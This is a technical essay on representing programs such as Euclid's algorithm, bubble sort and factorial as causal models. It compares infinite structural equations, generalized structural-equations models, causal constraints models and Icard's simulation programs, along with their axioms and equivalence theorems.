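One could get around this by allowing a time ω that comes after all the natural numbers. But the equation for G is also impossible to compute. Suppose an algorithm computed it and were run on a tape on which every H_t is 0. It would eventually have to output "none", having read nothing from later than some step n. If H_(n+1) were changed to 1, the algorithm would read the same values and output "none" again, although the correct value would now be A_(n+1).

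An algorithm for G would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide for any program and input whether the program ever stops. The equation for G is not specific to Euclid's algorithm, so one could fill in the flags for any other program, finding each H_t by running that program for t steps. G would then be "none" exactly if the program runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this in general. No algorithm can compute G even though Euclid's algorithm halts on every input, because the equation has to give a value for every computable tape, including those that no ordinary run would produce.

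A computable model cannot leave G undefined when the program never stops, because its equations must always give a value. The single equation G = gcd(A_0, B_0) is easy to compute, but it would still give 6 after the intervention B_1 := 7.

What one can have is a variable for the output as of step n:

G_n = A_n if H_n = 1, and "not yet" otherwise

On the input (48, 18), G_n is "not yet" for n = 0, 1 and 2, and 6 from then on. With B_1 := 7, G_n is "not yet" up to n = 4, and 1 from n = 5. The effect of the intervention on the output therefore depends on the step at which the output is read. The intervention changes 6 to "not yet" at steps 3 and 4, and changes 6 to 1 from step 5 on.

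### Merging the steps of bubble sort

Geiger and colleagues describe a cyclic model of bubble sort made by merging the variables of an infinite model. The program repeatedly goes through the list from left to right, swapping neighbouring items if the left one is larger, and halts after a pass with no swaps.

The variables form a grid with infinitely many rows and columns. Row j contains the list after j − 1 passes, so row 1 is the input list, and X_i^j is the item in place i of row j. For a list of three items, one sets the first three variables of row 1 and leaves the others blank, so the same model covers lists of every length. Within a pass, Z_i^j is the result of a comparison, and Y_i^j is the larger of the two items compared, which the program carries to the right. The smaller item goes into place i of the next row.

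The list (3, 2, 1) gives these rows:

| Row | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Rows 3 and 4 are the same, so the list is sorted. (The equations in the paper need a correction to produce this table. They give X and Y the same rule, although one should take the smaller item and the other the larger. The paper's formula for a whole pass would lose the 3, because it compares the next item with the one just put down when it should use the largest item so far.)

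The model has no halting flag. Ordinary runs do not require one because another pass leaves a sorted list unchanged, but after a late intervention the model behaves differently from the program. If someone sets the first item of row 10 to 9, the model sorts the list again and row 11 is (2, 3, 9), whereas the program stopped long before row 10.

Geiger and colleagues then simplify the model in three steps:

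1. They marginalize the Y and Z variables. Each row then depends directly on the row above it, and the comparisons within a pass disappear.
2. They merge each column into one variable, leaving out row 1. The new variable for place 1 has the value 2, 1, 1, 1, ..., and the one for place 2 has the value 1, 2, 2, 2, .... The model is now cyclic, because each column needs items from other columns at earlier rows.
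3. They replace each column by the value at which it settles, which gives 1, 2 and 3. The equations now take an unsorted list to a sorted one.

The same steps work for Euclid's algorithm. On the input (48, 18), merging all the A_t after step 0 gives 18, 12, 6, 6, ..., and merging the B_t gives 12, 6, 0, 0, .... The merged model is cyclic because each sequence depends on the other. The sequences settle at (6, 0), which is a fixed point of the cyclic equations for the loop. Unlike those equations, the merged model determines which fixed point the program reaches, because it keeps the inputs as separate variables.

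But, as with a single variable for the whole run, no intervention corresponds to B_1 := 7 any more. The third step also has to find the value an infinite sequence settles on, which, like G, cannot be computed for programs in general. Sorting and greatest common divisors avoid this problem only because another method can compute their results from the inputs.

### Writing down an infinite graph

The four equations for Euclid's algorithm describe infinitely many variables because every step follows the same rules. The causal diagram with symmetry is one proposal for doing this with programs in general. It shows the repeated part of the graph once and marks where further copies attach.

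The usual example is the factorial function, which multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to n. A program can compute it by calling itself: the factorial of 0 is 1, and the factorial of any larger n is n times the factorial of n − 1. The repeated part has three variables:

- n, the input
- r, the result of a copy of this part in which n is one smaller
- f = 1 if n = 0, and n × r otherwise

The second line refers to the whole part, including itself, so this short description generates an endless series of copies. A function call is also a kind of intervention here, because it copies the part and replaces the value of n in the copy.

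Let N_k and F_k be the input and result of copy k. For the factorial of 4, N_0 to N_4 are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and F_4 to F_0 are 1, 1, 2, 6 and 24. Setting F_2 to 10, as if the call for 2 had returned 10, gives F_1 = 30 and F_0 = 120. Setting N_1 to 7 instead makes the program call itself more often, as B_1 := 7 made Euclid's algorithm run longer, and gives F_0 = 4 × 5,040 = 20,160.

Some computable models have no repeated parts of this kind, such as one in which the equation for X_k depends on whether k is prime. One can still represent them with repeated parts by giving each copy a counter and having it compute which rule applies. The restriction to repeated parts therefore rules out very little.

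A more serious difficulty is that the factorial graph is not well-founded, because F_0 depends on F_1, which depends on F_2, and so on without end. This doesn't affect the answer for the factorial of 4, since F_4 is 1 whatever the later copies contain. A computer that works out only the values it needs would stop there. On the input −1, however, n never reaches 0 and the program calls itself forever. The equations still have a solution in which every F_k is 0, so solving them would wrongly suggest that the program returns 0. If the values must be whole numbers, this is the only solution.

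Writing Euclid's algorithm in the same style brings back the missing output variable. Let R_k be the answer that the program will eventually give if it continues from step k:

R_k = A_k if H_k = 1, and R_(k+1) otherwise

On the input (48, 18), R_3 is 6, and R_2, R_1 and R_0 have the same value. With B_1 := 7, R_5 is 1, and so is R_0. R_0 therefore gives the final output, and its equation depends on only three other variables. But R_0 cannot be placed in a time map, because it would have to come after R_1, which would have to come after R_2, and so on.

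If the program halts, some flag is 1 and the answer passes back to R_0. If we hold b at 5 throughout the run, every flag is 0 and the equations become R_0 = R_1, R_1 = R_2, R_2 = R_3, and so on. This is Peters and Halpern's chain, which is solved by setting every R variable to the same number, whatever that number is.

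## What if the model lists the outcomes of interventions instead of giving equations?

A structural causal model has equations for working out what happens under each intervention. Peters and Halpern propose a model that gives these outcomes directly, without specifying how they come about. They call it a generalized structural-equations model (GSEM), although it need not contain any equations.

### The definition

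A GSEM has two parts, a signature and an outcome map. The signature lists the variables whose values come from outside the model, the variables inside it, the possible values of each, and the allowed interventions, which are those the modeller considers feasible or meaningful. There may be infinitely many variables, and a variable may have infinitely many possible values.

The outcome map F takes a context u (the values of the outside variables) and an allowed intervention I, and returns a set F(u, I) of outcomes. Each outcome gives a value to every variable inside the model. The set may contain one outcome, several or none.

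The only requirement on F is that if I sets X to x, then X = x in every outcome in F(u, I). Any map that meets this requirement is a GSEM. Every structural causal model becomes a GSEM if F returns the model's solutions after each intervention.

### Euclid's algorithm as a GSEM

Suppose we care only about held-throughout interventions and about how the program ends. Then the context is the input, and three variables are enough: the final values of a and b, and the number n of completed passes. For the input (48, 18), F includes these entries:

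| Intervention | Outcome (a, b, n) |
|---|---|
| none | (6, 0, 3) |
| hold a at 48 | (48, 0, 2) |
| hold b at 0 | (48, 0, 0) |
| hold b at 5 | no outcome |

In the third row the loop never starts, so a keeps its initial value. The empty set in the last row is one way to record that the program never halts. Unlike the cyclic equations for the loop, this model includes the input as its context, and F gives the right answer for each input.

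This small model cannot represent single-step interventions. If someone sets b to 12 after the first pass, the program overwrites it and still ends with b = 0, so an entry for "b := 12" would violate the one requirement on F. The solution is again to include a copy of each program variable for every step. F then returns the values the program would produce with the chosen changes.

We can also include the final output G, which is 6 on this input and 1 after B_1 := 7. Ibeling and Icard's computable models could not include G, but a GSEM can, because it does not require a time for each variable or an algorithm for F.

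### The shell game

The second and third rows of the table have the same final values of a and b but different values of n. No structural causal model over these three variables can reproduce both rows. Neither intervention sets n, so n would still follow its own equation, which gives only one value when the input is (48, 18), a = 48 and b = 0.

Peters and Halpern make the point with a game. Suzy faces two shells, and shell 1 hides a dollar. She turns over one shell, and the house then turns over the other. S_1 and S_2 are 1 if the corresponding shell has been turned over, and Z is the amount she wins. The model allows only two interventions:

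- S_1 := 1 leads to S_1 = 1, S_2 = 1, Z = 1
- S_2 := 1 leads to S_1 = 1, S_2 = 1, Z = 0

Both shells end up turned over either way, so an equation for Z in terms of S_1 and S_2 would have to give both 1 and 0 for the same inputs. An intervention in a structural causal model can affect other variables only through the values it sets, but the outcome in a GSEM can also depend on which intervention someone made.

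An extra variable for Suzy's choice would make the equations work again. Peters and Halpern consider this variable redundant, because the intervention already describes her choice. For Euclid's algorithm, I would not call the extra variables redundant, because they represent the steps of the loop.

 The two rows differ in n because the runs behind them differ, and a model with only final values leaves the runs out.

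Physical systems can behave the same way. In Mooij's bathtub example, cutting the tub at a given height so that it overflows changes the outflow through the drain, but sealing a full tub at the same height does not.

### Getting the equations back

Since F can be almost anything, one may ask what would make a GSEM behave like a set of equations. Halpern had earlier found axioms for structural causal models, and a GSEM can violate three of them:

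- Composition: if an intervention leads to an outcome with W = w, then setting W to w as well keeps that outcome's other values possible.
- Reversibility: suppose setting Y to y gives W = w, setting W to w gives Y = y, and all other variables agree. Then the same values are possible with neither Y nor W set.
- Uniqueness: fixing all variables but one leaves exactly one outcome.

Peters and Halpern prove that if the signature is finite and allows all interventions, a GSEM that satisfies the axioms has the same outcomes as some structural causal model. Adding an axiom that forbids circular chains of influence yields exactly the acyclic models. One recovers the equation for X by setting all the other variables to each combination of values and recording the value X takes.

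The table for Euclid's algorithm violates composition. Without intervention, the program ends with a = 6 and b = 0, so composition requires that a = 6 still be possible when b is held at 0, but the table gives a = 48. This cannot happen in a structural causal model, because replacing a variable's equation with the value the variable has in a solution leaves that solution intact. In the program, b reaches 0 only after three passes through the loop, and holding it at 0 from the start keeps the loop from running.

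The shell game, by contrast, satisfies every axiom, but only because it allows so few interventions. If we could also set S_1 and S_2 to 1 together, composition would require both Z = 1 and Z = 0 to be possible, but uniqueness would allow only one. The theorem therefore does not hold when the signature restricts interventions. Halpern and Peters show that the axioms are then no longer complete for structural causal models, because some statements that hold in all such models do not follow from the axioms.

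### Axioms for infinite signatures

One of the basic axioms is that X has some value. If X can only be 1, 2 or 3, the axiom is "X = 1 or X = 2 or X = 3". If X can be any whole number, the axiom would be infinitely long, so it can't be written in the formal language, which contains only finite formulas.

Halpern and Peters replace the axiom with a rule of inference. Suppose we can prove that, after some intervention, a claim would rule out every value of X that the formulas mention and also one value that they don't. The rule then lets us conclude that the claim is false after that intervention. The formulas don't distinguish between the unmentioned values, so if the claim rules out one of them, it rules out all of them. The claim must then be false, because X has to have some value.

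The rule depends on formulas being able to compare values only for equality. If they could also contain "greater than", the rule would let us derive false statements. For example, since a number greater than 2 is neither 2 nor 1, we could derive that no number is greater than 2. Halpern and Peters also limit the language to countably many named variables, values and interventions, which is enough for a program on whole numbers.

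With this rule, the basic axioms are complete for all GSEMs. One can add any combination of the axioms for composition, at least one outcome, at most one outcome, and acyclicity. Reversibility and uniqueness are excluded because they refer to all, or all but one, of the variables at once.

The acyclicity axiom has to cover variables jointly, because a GSEM can allow several outcomes for one intervention. In an example with three bits, setting C to 0 makes A and B equal, and setting C to 1 makes them different. Either way, A and B can each be 0 or 1, so checking them separately shows no effect of C.

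Finite formulas also cannot express some differences between models. Halpern and Peters compare two GSEMs with variables X_1, X_2, X_3, ..., each 0 or 1, and no interventions. The first model's outcomes are all the assignments with finitely many 0s, and the second's are all those with finitely many 1s. Every finite pattern of values occurs in both, so the two models satisfy the same formulas. If X_i = 1 means that a machine is idle at step i, the machine eventually stays idle in the first model and eventually stays busy in the second, but no formula can express this difference. This happens only with infinitely many outcomes. The GSEM for Euclid's algorithm has at most one outcome per intervention, so the formulas it satisfies determine its outcomes.

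### Constraints that interventions switch off

A full list of F's entries for Euclid's algorithm would be infinite, so in practice F needs a shorter description. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) describes one option, called a causal constraints model. It consists of relations between variables, each with a list of the interventions under which it remains active. For example, supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price. The outcomes of an intervention are the assignments that agree with it and satisfy every active relation.

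If A and B are the inputs, three constraints determine the final values of a and b under every held-throughout intervention:

| Constraint | When it is active |
|---|---|
| b = 0 | always |
| gcd(a, b) = gcd(A, B) | when nobody holds a or b |
| a = A | when someone holds b but not a |

Holding b at 5 contradicts the first constraint, so there is no outcome, as in the earlier table.

Blom and colleagues designed these models for systems at equilibrium, such as a basic enzyme reaction. An enzyme binds a substrate to form a complex, which then splits into a product and the free enzyme, while substrate flows in and product flows out. Setting all rates of change to zero gives one equation for each of the four concentrations. Like the equations for the latched loop, these equations have many solutions. Which one the system settles into depends on the total amount of enzyme, free and bound, which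 the reaction never changes. This total has the same role as the greatest common divisor in Euclid's algorithm.

Blom and colleagues prove that no structural causal model over the four concentrations can represent this behaviour. Fixing any three concentrations at values that allow an equilibrium shows what the equation for the fourth must be. These four equations do not contain the starting amounts, so they cannot determine which equilibrium the system reaches.

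Peters and Halpern prove that GSEMs and causal constraints models are equally expressive if the constraints models also have a set of allowed interventions. But their translation from a GSEM uses a separate constraint for every intervention, so it doesn't shorten the description. The three constraints for Euclid's algorithm are short because we already know what the loop computes. They leave out the passes through the loop, as the single equation G = gcd(A, B) does.

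### Runs that decide which events occur

Molecular biologists use rule-based models, in which the events that occur depend on how a run unfolds. A rule specifies a local pattern of molecules, a change to that pattern, and a rate. A simulation applies the rules at random times, and each change affects which rules can apply next. In *Counterfactual Resimulation for Causal Analysis of Rule-Based Models* (2018), Laurent, Yang and Fontana note that structural equations do not easily fit such models, and they define counterfactuals differently.

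Their example has one substrate and one kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules. The two can bind, and while they are bound the kinase slowly attaches a phosphate to the substrate. The kinase normally lets go quickly, but if it carries a phosphate itself, it holds on for longer. One run goes as follows:

1. The kinase binds the substrate.
2. It lets go.
3. The kinase gains a phosphate.
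4. It binds the substrate again.
5. The substrate gains a phosphate.
6. The kinase lets go.

Suppose we want to know whether the substrate would have gained its phosphate without step 3. A new simulation from that point would mix the effect of the missing step with the effect of new random choices, so Laurent and colleagues separate chance from the rules. They imagine a bell for every possible event, ringing at random times. When a bell rings, its event happens if the molecules are in the right state, and otherwise nothing happens. An intervention blocks certain events but doesn't change when the bells ring.

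Counterfactual resimulation keeps everything known about the bells from the original run and draws the rest at random. If the intervention blocks the kinase from gaining a phosphate, step 4 still happens, but the kinase can now let go quickly. This was impossible at this point in the original run, so that run contains no information about when the bell for a quick release rang. The algorithm draws a time for that bell, and the kinase most likely lets go before the substrate gains a phosphate. In a test with 10,000 molecules of each kind, the method took on average less than 50% longer per event than ordinary simulation.

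Peters and Halpern turn this procedure into a GSEM. The context contains the starting mixture and the times of all the bells, and the allowed interventions block events. Each intervention then has exactly one outcome. Euclid's algorithm is similar but involves no chance, since the current value of b determines whether the loop runs again.

Laurent and colleagues also explain why the outcome changes. In the original run, the kinase's phosphate prevented a quick release that would have prevented the substrate from gaining its phosphate. They prove that whenever an intervention makes an event disappear, a chain of such "enables" and "prevents" links leads from a blocked event to the one that disappeared. They find the links by checking which parts of the molecules each event tests and changes, using information in the rules that F does not contain.

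### Generality at the cost of mechanism

A GSEM records the outcome of each intervention but not the mechanism that produces it. If we change only one entry in the GSEM for Euclid's algorithm, so that the intervention B_1 := 7 leads to G = 99, the result is still a GSEM. The equations of the infinite model rule it out because they apply the same remainder rule on every pass, regardless of earlier interventions.

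Peters and Halpern accept that GSEMs have no causal graph in general, and that graphical tools such as the do-calculus, a set of rules for reasoning about the effects of interventions, do not apply to them. They think the loss is worth it because GSEMs cover differential equations, rule-based models and systems that mix continuous and discrete change, and any definition that refers only to interventions and outcomes still applies to them. The definition of an exact transformation refers only to interventions and outcomes, so a GSEM could serve as the high-level model H, though an implementation claim may require more than matching outcomes.

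A definition that carries over to these models may not work well in them. Peters and Halpern apply a standard definition of "actual cause", which requires a cause to have no unnecessary parts, to a room that cools while its heater is off. Any period with the heater off contains a shorter one that also made the room colder, so no period counts as a cause of the final temperature. A single instant does count in their example, but they do not expect this solution to work in general.

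Two other proposals keep more of the structure of ordinary causal models. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) keeps the equations and adds constraints for non-causal relationships, such as total cholesterol being the sum of its components. Someone who sets the total must also say which component is free to change. Mooij's models, which specify the equation that an intervention replaces, are less general than causal constraints models but keep a graph and a version of the do-calculus. Neither proposal fills in the steps of a loop that a model leaves out.

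*Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?* (2017) argues that finding actual causes requires an analysable, finite symbolic description of how a system changes over time. The definition of a GSEM does not require such a description, but Peters and Halpern give one in each of their applications, specifying F through differential equations or a simulation procedure. That description then contains the mechanism. For Euclid's algorithm, the obvious finite description of F is the program itself, plus a rule for how an intervention changes or blocks its writes.

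## Can the program itself serve as the causal model?

Icard proposes to use the program itself as the causal model and to treat an intervention as a change to its code. Running the changed program shows what the intervention would do, so nobody has to write equations or list outcomes. A while-loop can be written in finite text, yet it accepts every input and makes as many passes as the input requires. But programs in general break rules that acyclic sets of equations obey, so one has to work out which programs are causal models in the same sense.

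### Changing the code

Icard formalises programs as Turing machines, which read and write symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of instructions. In Icard's version, one tape holds infinitely many variables X_0, X_1, X_2, ..., each a whole number written as a row of 1s. At the start, only finitely many variables differ from 0. The machine changes the values as it runs, and if it halts, the values on the tape are the result. A program used in this way is a simulation model.

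An intervention turns the program into a new one that skips every write to the held variables. For Euclid's algorithm with a held at 48, the new program amounts to this:

```
a := 48
while b ≠ 0:  r := a mod b;  b := r
```

The instruction "a := b" has been deleted. We cannot simply delete an instruction from a Turing machine, because the same instruction may write to different variables at different times, depending on the machine's position on the tape. Icard's new program therefore has to check each instruction before carrying it out.

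Intervening on a program gives a new run, while intervening on a set of equations gives new equations to solve. Icard writes that structural equations "do not simulate; they describe".

Running a program is attractive partly because an intervention can change how many variables matter. In Icard's example, some students forget to bring a pencil to an exam. A student is prepared if they brought a pencil or if there are enough spares for everyone who needs one. If there are too few spares, nobody gets one. The program loops over the students to record who brought a pencil, compares the number who didn't with the number of spares, and loops over the students again to record who is prepared.

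The same short program covers any number of students. Suppose there are 20 students, three of them forgot their pencils, and there are three spares, so everyone is prepared. If someone raises the number of students to 25 and the five new students have no pencils either, both loops make five more passes. The program then counts eight students without pencils and only three spares, and those eight are unprepared. If the program instead sets the number of spares equal to the number of students, everyone is still prepared with 25 students.

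### Alf, Bea and Cam

Icard's main example has no loop. If Alf were in trouble, either of two neighbours, Bea and Cam, would gladly step in, but each would stay at home if the other had already set off. Each looks once to see whether the other is there. If not, they get ready and set off without looking again. The example has five variables, each 0 or 1:

- A: Alf is in trouble
- B and C: whether Bea (B) and Cam (C) go to Alf
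- D and E: whether Bea (D) and Cam (E) have formed the intention to go

All of them start at 0, and the program has four lines:

```
if C = 0 and A = 1:  D := 1
if B = 0 and A = 1:  E := 1
B := D
C := E
```

If someone sets A to 1, both neighbours form the intention in the first two lines and both go in the last two. If someone holds B at 1 as well, the second line does nothing, E stays at 0, and Cam does not go.

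Icard calls X a direct cause of Y if there are two interventions that hold every variable except Y fixed, differ only in the value they give X, and lead to different final values of Y. In the neighbours' program, for instance, C is a direct cause of D. If A is 1 and the other variables are fixed, D ends at 1 when C is 0, and at 0 when C is 1. The full list of arrows is A → D, A → E, C → D, B → E, D → B and E → C. Four of them form the cycle B → E → C → D → B.

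The cycle causes no trouble in the program, because the lines run in a fixed order, but it does when the program is transcribed directly into equations. In those equations, D = 1 exactly if A = 1 and C = 0, E = 1 exactly if A = 1 and B = 0, B = D, and C = E. When A = 1, they have two solutions, one in which only Bea goes and one in which only Cam goes. Bea and Cam don't both go in either solution.

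For Euclid's algorithm, Icard's definition gives a graph with no arrows. To test whether a directly causes r, we hold a and b at fixed values and check the final value of r. If b is held at 0, the loop never starts, and r keeps its starting value whatever a is. If b is held at any other number, the loop never ends, and r has no final value. The other pairs of variables fail the test for similar reasons. Even if we counted never halting as another final value, a would not directly cause anything.

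On the input (48, 18), a program that makes one pass through the loop and then stops has the expected arrows: a and b are direct causes of r, b is a direct cause of a, and r is a direct cause of b. The definition compares only the values left on the tape when a program halts. Holding b at anything other than 0 prevents the loop from halting, so the comparison misses each pass's influence on the next.

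Icard proves that if an algorithm can list the arrows of a graph, some program has exactly that graph. The program finds the first two variables that are not 0 and searches the list for an arrow between them, in a direction that depends on their values. If it finds the arrow, it copies the value of the cause into the effect and halts; otherwise it searches forever. A program's graph can therefore contain cycles or an infinite backward chain of causes, and either can leave a set of equations without a unique solution.

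Icard also points out that the arrows mix different kinds of dependence. In the exam program, an arrow runs from the number of students to the variable for whether the 25th student brought a pencil. But the number of students only determines whether there is a 25th student, which is not what people ordinarily mean by causing something.

### Composition fails

The neighbours' program breaks the rule of composition. If Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both go. By composition, Cam should still go if Alf is in trouble and Bea is also set to go, but the program then ends with C = 0.

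Euclid's algorithm breaks the rule too, as its outcome on (48, 18) with b held at 0 has already shown. One can test a and r in the same way, by holding each at the value it has at the end of the ordinary run (with r starting at 0):

| Intervention | Final (a, b, r) |
|---|---|
| none | (6, 0, 0) |
| hold a at 6 | (6, 0, 0) |
| hold b at 0 | (48, 0, 0) |
| hold r at 0 | (18, 0, 0) |

With r held at 0, the first pass sets a to 18 and b to 0, and the loop stops. Holding a at its final value doesn't change the result on any input. The value of b is always a multiple of the greatest common divisor g, so dividing g by b leaves a remainder of g if b is larger than g, and 0 if they are equal. Either way, the loop soon ends at (g, 0).

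In these examples, holding a variable at its final value also changes the value it has earlier in the run. Programs can break composition more directly, by testing whether anyone is holding a variable. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* gives code that flips a variable between 0 and 1, checks whether the flip worked, and flips it back. One could put a similar test in front of Euclid's loop:

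```
t := b;  b := b + 1
if b = t then a := 0 and stop
b := t
while b ≠ 0:  r := a mod b;  a := b;  b := r
```

In an ordinary run, b + 1 differs from t, so the program restores b and returns the greatest common divisor. If someone holds b fixed at any value, the addition has no effect and the program returns 0. No ordinary run would reveal this behaviour. Since a program can behave differently just because someone intervened, few rules hold for all programs.

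*Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) shows that composition also fails for some sets of equations whose laws allow several outcomes. A weaker version of the rule, about what might happen instead of what would happen, still holds for those equations. The neighbours' program has exactly one outcome for each intervention, so the two versions are equivalent and both fail.

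### Does every variable need a time?

Ibeling and Icard accept that the neighbours' example depends on an ambiguity about when Bea goes to help, and that giving each variable a time would remove the ambiguity. In *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, they object that requiring times in every case would be "excessively stringent". People say "if Bea were going to help" without saying when, and researchers often leave times out of structural causal models too.

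They add that some programs are black boxes, whose users do not know what happens at which step. An image generator might produce pictures with a blue sky and clouds when asked for a cityscape, but no clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky. The user can observe both results without knowing the steps in between, and a theory that requires composition could not describe both.

This is a reasonable defence of simulation models as an account of how people use "if" and "would", and both authors cite evidence that people reason about such questions by mental simulation. It is a weaker defence of using them to explain how a machine works. Icard does not claim that simulation models capture causality better than other frameworks, and says that structural equations may often be more useful for causal explanation in science. Nothing is hidden in Euclid's algorithm either, since the code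 shows which value b has on each pass.

Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models*, where every intervention must specify the step at which it happens. In one of their examples, a medicine works only if the patient takes it on two consecutive days. A patient who takes it every other day never recovers, so knowing only that the medicine was taken twice is not enough to determine whether the patient recovers.

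They read each equation as giving a variable's next value from the present values of the others, with all variables changing together. A cycle in the graph then does no harm, because it never makes a variable depend on its own value at the same step. The equations for the neighbours, which had two solutions when read without times, now produce a single sequence. With A at 1 throughout and the other variables starting at 0, it goes as follows:

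| Step | D | E | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both neighbours set off at step 2, see each other, give up, and later start again. In Icard's story, however, nobody looks more than once. To reproduce that, we have to latch the intentions, so that D and E stay at 1 once they reach it. All four variables then stay at 1 from step 2 on. If someone holds B at 1 from step 0, E never becomes 1 and Cam stays at home.

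Both of Icard's conditionals are now true, and composition also holds. In the run without the second intervention, Bea was not yet on her way at steps 0 and 1, so holding B at 1 from the start gives it different values at those steps from the ones it would have had anyway.

The same explanation works for Euclid's algorithm. "The run ends with b = 0" refers to B_3 and the copies after it. Fixing B_3 at 0 leaves A_3 at 6, as composition requires. Holding b at 0 from the start also changes B_0, B_1 and B_2, which would have been 18, 12 and 6, so composition does not determine the value of a. The failure came from using the name b for both the final value and the values throughout the run.

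### Programs that behave like equations

Ibeling and Icard ask which programs give the same answers as some set of equations. Their programs have two tapes, one for scratch work and one with a square for each of infinitely many variables. These squares start blank. If a program writes a value for every variable, those values are its solution. An intervention again blocks writes to the variables it holds fixed. It may fix infinitely many of them at values other than 0, and storing all these values first would take forever, so the modified program alternates between storing them and running the original.

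The programs must also meet four conditions:

- Write-once: the program never erases or overwrites a variable. (The paper calls the variable tape "write-only", but the program may also read it.)
- Functional: holding variables at the values they would have had anyway changes nothing. If an intervention leads to a certain solution, then also holding any further variables at their values in that solution leads to the same solution.
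- Monotone: an algorithm can assign a natural number to each variable as its time, so that whenever X influences Y, X has the earlier time. X influences Y if, for some choice of other held variables, changing the value at which one holds X changes Y.
- Always complete: the program eventually writes every variable, under every intervention that an algorithm can describe.

The write-once condition rules out the test that adds 1 to b and then restores it, but a program can still detect an intervention by reading a square before writing to it. Suppose a program sets Y to 0 if the square for X is blank and to 1 otherwise, then writes 0 to X and every remaining variable. An ordinary run gives X = 0 and Y = 0, but holding X at 0 gives Y = 1. This program meets every condition except the functional one. It is even monotone, because Y is 1 at whatever value X is held, so X does not influence Y under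 the definition.

The neighbours' program needs almost no change to become write-once, but it is neither functional nor monotone. When A is 1, changing either B or C changes the other, so neither can come first.

Composition holds for every program that meets the four conditions, as expected, since the functional condition is nearly the same as composition. Structural causal models always obey composition, so a program that violated it could not match one. It is less obvious that the four conditions are also sufficient for a match.

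### The equivalence theorem

By Ibeling and Icard's Theorem 1, these programs are equivalent to computable structural causal models, the infinite models whose equations and time order an algorithm can compute. Every such model can be matched with a program that meets the four conditions, and every such program with a model, so that the two have the same solution under every computable intervention. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (Ibeling and Icard, 2020) extends the result to programs that use random bits.

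To turn equations into a program, one writes a loop that goes through all the variables and calls a subroutine, CALC(X), on each:

1. If X already has a value, CALC(X) does nothing.
2. Otherwise it runs the algorithm for X's equation. Whenever the algorithm asks for the value of another variable Y, the subroutine looks at Y's square and uses the value there.
3. If Y's square is blank and Y has an earlier time than X, it first calls CALC(Y).
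4. If Y's square is blank and Y does not have an earlier time, it supplies an arbitrary value. This is safe because the equation for X gives the same result whatever value Y has.
5. When the algorithm finishes, the subroutine writes the result to X.

The calls in step 3 always come to an end, because each goes to an earlier time and the times are natural numbers.

In the infinite model of Euclid's algorithm on (48, 18), the loop might reach A_2 when only the inputs have values. A_2 equals A_1 if H_1 is 1 and B_1 otherwise, so the program needs the flag H_1. H_1 depends on H_0, which is 0 because B_0 is 18, and on B_1, which is 48 mod 18 = 12. H_1 is therefore 0, and the program sets A_2 to 12. A_1 has no value yet and gets one later. If an intervention holds B_1 at 7, the program reads that value, H_1 is again 0, and A_2 becomes 7. Both results agree with the equations.

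The program is functional because only CALC(X) writes to X, and the rest of the program uses the value in the square regardless of how it got there.

Conversely, we can derive an equation for each variable from a program. To evaluate the equation for X, we run the program with every other variable held at its given value until the program writes to X, and the value written is the result. An algorithm can do this, and it always finishes because the program writes every variable under every computable intervention.

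This procedure gives back the original equations when applied to a program for the unrolled loop. To find A_2 from a tape with H_1 = 0 and B_1 = 7, we hold all the other variables at their values on the tape and run the program until it writes to A_2. The program reads the flag H_1, copies B_1, and writes 7, even if the tape also has A_0 = 48 and B_0 = 18, which would ordinarily make B_1 equal to 12.

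We still need to show that the equations and the program have the same solution. If the program fills the tape with the values v after some intervention, the functional condition implies that holding all the variables except X at their values in v still gives X its value in v. So v satisfies each equation and therefore solves the model.

The converse uses the time order. The equation for X runs the program with every other variable held fixed, including those with later times, whereas an ordinary run does not hold them fixed. The program reads only finitely many squares before it writes to X, so we can get from one run to the other by changing finitely many variables, one at a time. If releasing the variables at X's own time or later changed the value of X, at least one of these single changes would change it too. That variable would then influence X without having an earlier time, which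 the monotone condition forbids. So releasing these variables does not affect X, and going through the times in order shows that the two solutions agree.

### What happens to the loop

A program that meets the conditions never halts, because it has infinitely many variables to write. Euclid's algorithm in its usual form does not meet them, because it overwrites a and b on every pass and halts after assigning only three variables. The version that does meet them takes A_0 and B_0 as inputs and evaluates the equations of the unrolled and latched loop in order. For t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, it writes H_t, then A_(t+1) and B_(t+1).

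This program writes each variable once. Each step uses only the values of earlier variables and ends after a little arithmetic, whatever is held fixed. The program needs latching because without it, a run on (48, 18) would stop after three passes and never assign a value to A_4 or any later variable.

On (48, 18), this program writes A_3 = 6 and keeps writing 6 forever. With every B_t held at 5, it keeps writing 5 forever. The original program would halt in the first case but not in the second. The new program's two runs differ only in what they write, since H_t becomes 1 in the first and stays at 0 in the second.

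This limits how far the theorem supports the proposal to use the program as the causal model. The program that qualifies prints the values of the infinite model. It is a finite and convenient way to state that model, but it supports exactly the same claims about interventions as the equations do.

Adding a variable G for the final answer again causes problems. The program could write A_t to G as soon as some flag H_t is 1, which works in ordinary runs of Euclid's algorithm. But if we hold every B_t at 5, no flag is ever 1 and G stays blank, so the program is not always complete. It is also not monotone, because G still has no place in the time order.

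Ibeling and Icard consider relaxing the conditions to allow programs that leave some variables blank under some interventions, and equations that sometimes give no value. Every such set of equations still has an equivalent program, but they note simple counterexamples showing that some of these programs have no equivalent set of equations.

A program can violate reversibility, one of the axioms for structural causal models. One such program writes 0 to every variable unless X is held at 1 and the squares for Y and Z are both blank, in which case it runs forever without writing to either. With X held at 1 and Z held at 0, it gives Y = 0. With X held at 1 and Y held at 0, it gives Z = 0. Any equations that match these two results also have a solution when only X is held at 1, with all the other variables at 0, but the program has no solution in that case.

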